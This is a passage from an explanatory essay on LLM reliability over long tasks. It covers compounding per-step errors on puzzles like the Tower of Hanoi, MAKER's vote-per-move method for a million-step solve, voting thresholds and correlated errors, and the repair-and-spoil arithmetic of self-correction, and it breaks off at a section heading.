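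On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking matched or beat models with it. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near the point of collapse, the thinking models also began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle made little difference. Taken at face value, these results show a threshold in the value of extra thinking.

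But multiplication alone produces most of the pattern. Suppose that thinking raises the accuracy of each move from 99% to 99.9%:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0% | 0.03% |

Thinking cuts the error rate per move tenfold regardless of the number of disks, but it raises the success rate by 6 percentage points at three disks, 60 at seven and almost nothing at thirteen. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3% with each further disk. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden drop.

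Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticised the Apple study for leaving out this baseline. They calculated that even a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would solve the thirteen-disk puzzle only 44% of the time.

The Apple data partly fit this explanation. With ten disks, the models typically made their first error within about 100 moves. One error per 100 moves is 99% accuracy, which makes completing all 1,023 moves almost impossible. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks and after move 100 with ten. If accuracy per move were constant, the puzzle's length would not affect where the first error comes. The position of the first error varies a lot by chance, so this is only modest evidence against constant accuracy. Constant accuracy also doesn't explain why the models thought less as the puzzles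 got harder.

Other critics objected to the test itself. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that one of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The study marked models wrong for not solving these cases. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would exceed the models' output limits. In a small trial, several models did very well on the fifteen-disk version when he asked them for a program that prints the moves.

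Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than twelve disks, and the collapse remains. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. His test with programs shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it can carry it out for a thousand moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, shortened each answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Its results on River Crossing show that difficulty depends on more than the number of steps. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

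*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again reported abrupt declines. It defines the point of collapse as where accuracy falls fastest. A smooth curve that falls from near 100% to near zero also has such a point, so finding one isn't evidence of a qualitative change.

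### When accuracy is not constant

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured accuracy on eight repetitive tasks using 200,000 prompts. They found that a constant, independent error rate fits the results badly. They propose that a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant tokens, is always slightly off, and that the output goes wrong only when these small errors add up to a large enough total over the task.

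Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the amount of noise and the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. It fitted most of the tasks well, including a Tower of Hanoi task with the algorithm supplied. They take this as evidence that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once they made the model follow a fixed method.

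With two directions of error, the formula gives an accuracy of 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)) on a task of length *c*, where *r* is the noise. For a model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps, a constant error rate would give 71% accuracy at 50 steps and 25% at 200, while this formula gives 94% and 16%. Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, so the drop looks even more like a collapse, but the curve is still smooth. The tenfold rule also still holds: if the underlying errors are ten times smaller, the horizon is ten times longer.

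A single figure for step accuracy can also hide large differences between the parts of a step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B without thinking on a 400-step bookkeeping task and scored each part of a step separately. The model made no mistakes counting records over 8,000 steps in total. Its error rate in spotting repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second, partly because the hardest repeats came late.

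Errors are also not always independent. In Pai and Xian's experiment, seven long runs skipped the same eight of MD5's 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did.

### When a system can repair its errors

The horizon formula applies when every mistake is final. If a system catches and repairs some of its mistakes, only the rest count, and the horizon at 50% success becomes roughly 0.69 divided by the product of the error rate and the share of errors missed. With a 1% error rate and no repairs, the horizon is 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it to about 690, as does catching and repairing 90% of the errors. Doing both raises it to about 6,900, a gain more than five times the sum of the separate gains. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains simply add, as they do for any product.

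Models are often bad at catching their own errors. Partway through the bookkeeping task, Serval added ten to the model's count. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar behaviour in more realistic work. Across 2,518 recorded runs, agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. In the paper's mathematical model, how long an agent survives depends mainly on how fast it detects errors and recovers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear link to how full the context window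 was.

Tools can help, but only if the model uses them to check its work. Khan and colleagues let two OpenAI models write and run programs to solve a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to a method that worked. Other ways to catch errors include having several copies of a model vote on each step and having one model revise its own answer.

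## A million steps corrected by voting

In the Apple study, reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped solving the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) described a system called MAKER that completed the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no long reasoning before it answers. The model got about 99.8% of single moves right, which by the horizon-length formula gives it an even chance of completing only about 300 in a row. MAKER corrected the model's errors by voting on every move.

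### How MAKER works

MAKER calls the model once for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new positions, which the software copies into the next prompt. Prompts include nothing else from earlier replies, so they don't grow longer, and the model has no history of mistakes to imitate.

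Voting works only if almost nothing is lost when one call hands over to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that over a million steps, the loss at each handover must be about one in a million or smaller, however good the voting is. This is easy to achieve in the Tower of Hanoi, because a short list of disks completely describes the state of the puzzle.

For each move, the software collects replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if the move and the new positions match exactly. Asking for many moves per call would save calls, but the replies would rarely match. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at 99% accuracy per move, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of the whole task, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

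MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks the model again. Bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning, so MAKER doesn't try to repair these replies, as programmers usually would. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves when there should have been only one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it hit the token limit.

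Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Few replies were that long, so discarding them hardly changed average accuracy. The main benefit was fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability *p* and a single wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*. With *k* = 3, the right answer might win by four votes to one. Any particular order of those votes has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). If we swap every vote, the wrong answer wins by four to one, with probability (1 − *p*)⁴*p*. The first race is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every possible race and its mirror image, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For any *k*, the right answer therefore wins with probability

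1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is above 0.5, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is below one, and raising it to a higher power shrinks it towards zero, so a large enough *k* makes the right answer as likely to win as we want. At exactly 0.5, the right answer wins half the time for any *k*. Below 0.5, increasing *k* makes the right answer less likely to win. At *p* = 0.4, it wins 40% of the time with *k* = 1, 23% with *k* = 3 and 2% with *k* = 10.

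This is a true threshold because extra computation hurts below it and helps above it. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, identifies it with Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, in which a large jury almost always reaches the right verdict if each juror is slightly better than chance, and almost never does if each is slightly worse.

To solve the puzzle, the system has to win more than a million votes in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing that, it can lose only about one vote in ten million on average. On average, each call adds 2*p* − 1 to the right answer's lead, so a step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls. The costs below assume about a tenth of a cent per call, the price implied by Meyerson and colleagues' estimate for gpt-4.1-mini.

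| Step accuracy | Lead needed (*k*) | Calls per step | Cost of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | $3,500 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 | $4,700 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | $12,000 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 | $230,000 |
| 51% | 403 | 20,000 | $23 million |
| 50.1% | 4,029 | 2 million | $2.3 billion |

Near the threshold, the number of calls per step is about 2 divided by the square of *p* − 0.5, so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of calls. Just above 50%, extra computation helps in principle, but the task takes too many calls to be practical. Raising accuracy from 51% to 60% cuts the number of calls by a factor of a hundred.

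On a fixed budget, the system starts to work only at a step accuracy much higher than 50%, and its success rate then rises steeply but smoothly. With *k* fixed at 3, the chance of completing all the moves is 0.01% at 98% step accuracy, 34% at 99% and 88% at 99.5%. The rise becomes a sudden jump at 50% only with unlimited votes.

Accuracy and voting also reinforce each other more strongly than accuracy and error repair did in the previous calculation. A single call at 90% accuracy fails 10% of the time. Requiring a lead of two votes cuts this about eightfold, and raising the accuracy to 99% cuts it tenfold. Doing both cuts failures about 980-fold, compared with about 80-fold if the two gains simply multiplied. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains even on a logarithmic scale, because each extra vote reduces failures more when the model is more accurate.

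Longer tasks need few extra votes. At 99% accuracy, a task of a billion steps would need a lead of five votes instead of four.

### The run and the choice of model

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on single moves to estimate the cost of the full task. These estimates from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* are for a 95% chance of success:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Errors per step | Lead needed | Estimated cost |
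|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | $0.20 | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | $1.60 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | $4.40 | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | $0.40 | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini, but it needed the same lead and cost more per call. Even a perfect model must be called at least once per step, so a higher price per call adds up over a million steps. The model gpt-4.1-nano cost a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, but its accuracy was so close to the threshold that it needed far more votes. The best choice was a cheap model well above the threshold. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked cheaper still, but its hosting service was less reliable than OpenAI's, so Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini.

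They also ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent, because each run would contain about 22 errors, and two runs with independent errors would share one in only about one comparison in 20. Finding none rules out only a fairly strong tendency to fail on the same steps. The full run is much better evidence, since the right answer won every vote.

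After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so nearly all the cost came from those three rounds. One step needed 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, but in some replies the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two of the competing answers contained this illegal move but recorded the new positions differently, so their votes counted separately, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

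### Error correction in computers

Engineers have long known that redundancy can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts. John von Neumann studied circuits in which every component fails with a fixed probability and a layer of majority votes follows each layer of computation. According to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026), the redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, but the method works only if the failure rate is below a threshold. Similarly, the lead an answer needs to win one of MAKER's votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps in the task.

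A circuit has to meet a stricter standard than 50%, because the components that count the votes can fail too. MAKER counts its votes with ordinary software, which almost never miscounts. Quantum computing has a similar theorem. If each operation is accurate enough, adding parts can make the computation as reliable as we want, but above a certain error rate the extra parts introduce more errors than they remove.

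McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) point out in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* that digital hardware became so reliable that researchers largely set von Neumann's approach aside. They conjecture that neural networks running on noisy, energy-saving hardware also have a threshold.

Redundancy protects against random faults. It does much less against a mistake that every copy makes, and language models make plenty of those.

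### When wrong answers scatter or agree

The 50% threshold assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If the wrong votes are spread across several answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer is then four times as likely as any wrong one, and roughly 50 calls per step would be enough for a million-step task. If the same 60% all went to one wrong answer, no number of calls would help. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves more generally that voting works over any number of steps if the right answer leads every wrong one by some margin. The number of calls needed grows with one over the square of that margin.

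However, models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the vote was wrong, the right answer had usually been outvoted. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models judging text was worth only about two independent voters. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 language models, concludes that because of shared errors, adding members to a committee cannot bring its error rate below a certain minimum.

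Using one model many times has the same problem. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. It also reports that models' votes often concentrate on a single wrong answer.

For voting to make a long chain reliable, the right answer must be the most common one at every step, which is much more demanding than an average accuracy above 50%. With enough votes, each step becomes almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on whether it meets this condition. A model could be 99.9% accurate on average and still fail a million-step task almost every time because of a single step where its most common answer is wrong. Voting thus turns the product rule into something close to the weakest-link rule, where the hardest step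 determines whether the task succeeds.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. The player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping, which takes only 168 moves with 12 checkers on each side. OpenAI's o4-mini, making one move per call and voting with *k* = 3, solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. With 12 or more, the model got a few steps wrong more than half the time but made almost no errors on most of the others.

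With this method, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers a side but solved it 96% of the time with 16, so length alone can't explain the failures. The test didn't discard suspicious replies as MAKER does, but Pushkin and Abbé doubt that doing so would catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

Most of the errors came from writing out the new position. For example, o4-mini tended to lose a checker from a long run of identical ones. Every disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which makes copying easier, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too. If that worked, changing the notation would be enough to move a step across the threshold.

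They got past many of the hard steps with a different method. When the votes disagree, they ask the model for eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and take a vote on what these sequences imply for the current move. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 solved all those with 15. The method took o4-mini almost five times as many tokens as plain voting.

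GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two moves earlier. The extra computation helped because it let the model reach the answer in a different way, whereas more votes on the same prompt would have repeated the same mistake. The hard steps in this puzzle also differed largely from model to model, so a mixed group might do better than copies of one model, unlike the group that answered questions on Colombian law.

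### Tasks without a supplied plan

MAKER's prompt contained the whole method for solving the puzzle: move disk 1 one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1, and repeat. A short program could follow the same method, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a plan, separately from whether it can think of one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from the company whose lab built MAKER, describes idea generation and planning as the next step.

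The original paper includes a small experiment in that direction. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini multiplied large numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem into two simpler ones. They proposed several ways to split it and voted for one, then proposed solutions and voted on those. With more votes, accuracy rose until the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, both well above what a single call achieved. However, multiplication has a standard method that was certainly in the model's training data.

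Voting on plans is harder than voting on moves. Two good plans rarely match word for word, so a model has to judge which is best, and its judgement also has to be above the threshold. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a system for business tasks, handles this by splitting work into units small enough for several agents to produce comparable outputs and vote on them.

Other systems make their own plans without voting on each step. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) answers questions that take long web searches, and adds subtasks as results come in. It got 92.0% right, compared with 90.5% when it had to split up the work in advance. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) divides the operation of a phone among agents that plan, decide and act. Removing this division lowered success by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks, but the division didn't help significantly on short, single-screen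 tasks.

Models may also need training to divide up work well. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), untrained models generally made poor use of the option to hand parts of a long document to copies of themselves, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did only slightly better. The researchers had to teach their model specific strategies, such as counting the records in each part and adding up the results. MAKER did not have this problem because its designers had already decided what counted as a step.

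## Repeated checking and revising of an answer

A model asked the same question many times tends to repeat its most common mistake. The software can instead show the model its own answer, ask it to look for errors and write a new version, and then repeat the process with that version. Revising can correct a wrong answer, but it can also introduce errors into an answer that was already right.

### Repair and spoiling

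Suppose that in each round a model turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *b*, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *a*. If a share *p* of its answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it repairs, which happens at

*p* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this level by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = *b* = 0.10, accuracy settles at 50%, and a model that starts at 10% reaches 46% in ten rounds. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.15, accuracy settles at 75%, and the same model reaches 68% in ten rounds. A model that starts at 90% with those rates falls towards 75%.

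More rounds therefore help only if *b*/(*a* + *b*) is higher than the starting accuracy. Extra thinking changes from harmful to helpful at this threshold, as the hypothesis requires, but the change is gradual. When the ratio is only slightly above the starting accuracy, even unlimited rounds add very little.

The better a model's first answers are, the harder it is to improve on them. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that if 75% of the first answers are right, revising raises accuracy only if the model is more than three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely.

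The two rates depend on how well the model solves problems and how well it checks its answers. Suppose that in each round it keeps an answer that passes its check and otherwise solves the problem again from scratch, with a 10% chance of success. If the check rejects right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy stays at 10% however many rounds it runs. If the check rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, accuracy settles at 50%. The final odds of being right are the odds for a single attempt (here one to nine) multiplied by the ratio of the rejection rate for wrong answers to the rate for right ones (here nine). Doubling the single-attempt odds or halving the rejection rate for right answers would each raise accuracy from 50% to 67%, and doing both would raise it to 80%. The two improvements multiply the odds, but their combined gain in percentage points is slightly less than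 the sum of their separate gains.

### Adding a vote

The settling level changes smoothly with the two rates. A vote among independent runs makes this change sharp, on the same principle as MAKER's votes on single moves. The table assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong runs give the same answer.

| Chance of spoiling | Chance of repair | Settling level | Vote of 11 runs is right | Vote of 101 runs is right |
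|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 3% | 0% |
| 12% | 8% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8% | 12% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 5% | 15% | 75% | 97% | 100% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the settling level rises by 20 points, the accuracy of a vote of 11 by about 50, and the accuracy of a vote of 101 by 96. Voting alone would be useless on a question that the model first gets right 10% of the time, if its wrong answers agree. Revision can raise the model's accuracy on that question above the voting threshold, and voting can then raise it further.

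### Nine problems that voting could not solve

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this combination on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. They used 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number. A vote over 128 separate attempts had failed on nine of them.

They started 64 independent runs on each of the nine. In every round, the model checked its solution step by step and wrote a short report, then wrote a new solution with the report in view. It did this whether or not the report had found a mistake. The final vote pooled the last ten rounds of all 64 runs, and it was right on five of the nine problems:

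| Problem | Right on a single attempt | Right in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18% | 80% |
| Circles inside a triangle | 6% | 65% |
| Sequence of fractions | 8% | 40% |
| Lines across a disk | 8% | 20% |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0% | 25% |

On three of these five, most of the revised answers were still wrong. Accuracy on the disk problem quickly settled at 20%, which by the formula means the model was about four times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. The vote still succeeded because the wrong runs gave many different numbers, so the right answer could win with far fewer than half the votes.

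The pentagon problem is to find the smallest possible total distance from one point to the five corners. None of the 128 first attempts got it right, and accuracy was still rising after 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens. That token count is roughly the most a single run could use in 80 rounds, with two calls per round and up to 64,000 tokens per call. The vote drew on 64 runs.

A published extract from this problem shows how rough the checks could be. The model had given a minimum of about 74.37. Its check rejected this after calculating a value of 70.07 at another point, which is impossible because the true minimum is about 70.91. Rejecting 74.37 was still correct, and the next version reached the right answer with a muddled argument. A mathematician would have rejected that proof, but the competition scores only the final number.

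On the other four problems, fewer than 7% of answers were right after revision, and the vote failed again. More rounds don't help if the chance of repairing a wrong answer is close to zero.

Liu and colleagues also tried a procedure that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had designed for larger models, which accepts a solution after five successful checks in a row and gives up after ten failures in a row. With the small model, it solved only two of the nine problems, because it often gave up too early and sometimes accepted a wrong answer. If a wrong solution passes each check 60% of the time, it passes five in a row about 8% of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that, in a version that never gives up, a run that starts with a wrong solution ends with a right one at most half the time if a wrong solution is at least as likely to pass five checks in a row as to be repaired. With the leading models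 of 2025, which are much better at checking, Huang and Yang's procedure had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The contrast fits the idea that repeated checking and revising helps only once a model checks well enough, but two results from different models on different problems aren't enough to locate a threshold.

### Do the two rates predict real accuracy?

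Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured both rates in a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested some of the possible pairings of eight models with eight question sets, and on their graphs the predicted curves lay close to the measured ones. They also set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers it saw first. Its accuracy moved to the same final level each time, which matches the formula.

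That final level was often not very high. Yang and colleagues wrote that their theory "almost announces the death" of self-correction without outside feedback. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When they asked the model "Are you sure?", it abandoned so many right answers that its accuracy on school mathematics fell round after round.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model of repair and spoiling in *MarkovScale*. For one model with 7 billion parameters, they compared the predicted settling level with the accuracy it reached on five sets of mathematics problems. The average error was 2.9 percentage points, and on three of the five sets it was 0.1 points or less. This match is weaker evidence if the repair and spoiling rates came from the same runs as the accuracies, because once accuracy stops changing, repairs and spoiled answers must balance, and the formula then holds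 automatically. The forecast by Yang and colleagues from a single round is a stricter test.

Wang and colleagues' results also fit the rule about starting accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, up to 64 rounds of plain rethinking raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 71% to 91%. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, started and finished at 94.8%. Their own method skips revision when the starting accuracy looks higher than the settling level. It did better than plain rethinking in most tests, but it relies on a separate model trained to score answers, so its gains don't come from self-checking alone.

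Average rates can mislead when problems differ. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other half can't be repaired. Ignoring spoiled answers, the average repair rate falls from 20% at first to about 3% after five rounds, because almost all the errors left are unrepairable. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's rates stayed nearly constant over a few rounds, but the four problems still unsolved after hundreds of revisions in Liu and colleagues' experiment seem to be unrepairable errors. Reitich found that rates averaged over arithmetic problems of five depths predicted accuracy badly when the mix of depths changed. Measuring the rates separately for each depth cut the average prediction error from 7.1 to 3.8 points.

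### When revision made answers worse

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a model could improve its reasoning just by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to do this without outside feedback and sometimes got worse. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first, but only 183 after one round of revision. When the researchers let it revise only its wrong answers, it got 195 right.

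Reitich calculated from these totals that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, since only nine answers were wrong at first. With the perfect checker, it corrected exactly four. If it also corrected four without the checker, it made 12 of the 191 right answers wrong, or about 6%. Even that small rate made revision harmful, because so few answers needed correcting.

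The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers had succeeded on general tasks. Self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for the purpose, or on tasks unusually suited to it, such as those whose answers split into easily checked parts.

Since then, developers have trained models to check their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and assesses them. Its results improved substantially as the number of successive attempts rose from one to eight, although another model trained by the same team graded the proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists several systems built around checking and revising, including Aletheia, which works on research mathematics.

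Revision without such training is still a gamble. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 29 open models one chance to revise their answers. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. The repair-and-spoil formula gives the settling levels for three of the cases, assuming constant rates:

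| Model and test | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Settling level | Right after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 4% | 92% | 86% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy, because it started above the level at which its accuracy would settle after repeated revision. The smaller model's starting accuracy of 17% is far below its normal score on GSM8K, so revision probably fixed many answers that were badly formatted or cut short rather than badly reasoned.

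Better models may also find their remaining errors harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's errors are deeper. If this is common, improvements in solving problems are partly offset by a lower rate of fixing errors, which makes a sudden jump in performance from self-checking alone less likely.

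### Checkers outside the model

With a perfect outside checker, the software can stop as soon as an answer is right, so the model cannot later change it to a wrong one. Accuracy then eventually settles at 100%, provided the chance of repairing a wrong answer in each round is above zero. If that chance is 20%, eight rounds would repair 83% of the wrong answers.

Real models often do much worse than that. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models for short texts that met exact rules, such as a fixed number of words. A program listed every remaining violation after each draft, and the model could revise up to eight times. Final success rates ranged from 17% for a very small model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76% and Qwen3 32B only 56%.

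The program's checks were perfect in this test, so the failures came from revising the drafts. Failed runs often repeated, word for word, a draft the program had already rejected, and runs that did so were much less likely to recover. Some models barely responded to the feedback. When the feedback was to cut up to ten words or add up to 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical change in length was zero.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a similar bottleneck on multiple-choice questions with four options. Telling five models whether their first answer was wrong raised their accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points compared with letting them judge for themselves. A model that ruled out its wrong first choice and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time, and most of the models did worse.

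Outside feedback can also be wrong. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 84% of a set of arithmetic problems on its own, but only 67% after reading solutions by a weaker model, Mistral. Mistral's score rose from 35% to 85% after it read Llama's solutions. Program tests can also be wrong if a model writes them. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a correct program that passed all the official tests for its problem but failed a test derived from faulty reference code. A false failure like this leads the model to revise a program that already works.

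A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, almost never accepts an invalid proof. This matters most on hard problems, where a model produces many invalid proofs for each valid one, giving the checker more chances to accept an invalid one. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 100 attempts and keeps trying until the checker accepts one. If the checker also accepts 1% of invalid proofs, about half of the accepted proofs will be invalid. If it accepts only one invalid proof in 10,000, about 99% of the accepted proofs will be valid.

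Models that read ordinary written proofs fall far short of this standard. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts spend over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. They tested 29 models as checkers. The weaker models marked nearly every step correct, including the wrong ones. GPT-5 did best. Its accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong steps averaged 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble finding errors in its own solutions than in those of the two other models compared.

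Even so, the three models that wrote the solutions usually judged their own steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. A checker that approved everything would score the share of steps that were right, so the models' judgments carried some information. Thinking for longer also made them better checkers. The score for gpt-oss-20B rose from 60 to 71 between low and high reasoning effort, on a scale where a checker scores well only if it both passes right steps and catches wrong ones. Taking a vote among up to 16 of its quick checks hardly helped.

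## Reasoning habits that make longer thinking pay

Without an outside checker, whether longer thinking helps a model depends on how the model uses it. The model can notice that an approach has failed and try another, or it can waste its remaining tokens. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model needs certain reasoning habits before training can teach it to benefit from longer thinking. Their study comes close to a direct test of the hypothesis because they added the habits to a model that lacked them.

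### How training lengthens reasoning

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt by its final answer, and nobody tells the model how to reason or how much to write. If attempts in which the model tries again succeed more often, it learns to try again more often, and its answers get longer.

As with combined skills, a habit has to appear occasionally before training can strengthen it. Gandhi and colleagues ran 250 training steps with 256 puzzles per step and four attempts at each puzzle, or 256,000 attempts in total. A useful habit that appears in one attempt in 10,000 would turn up about 26 times.

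### Two models and one puzzle

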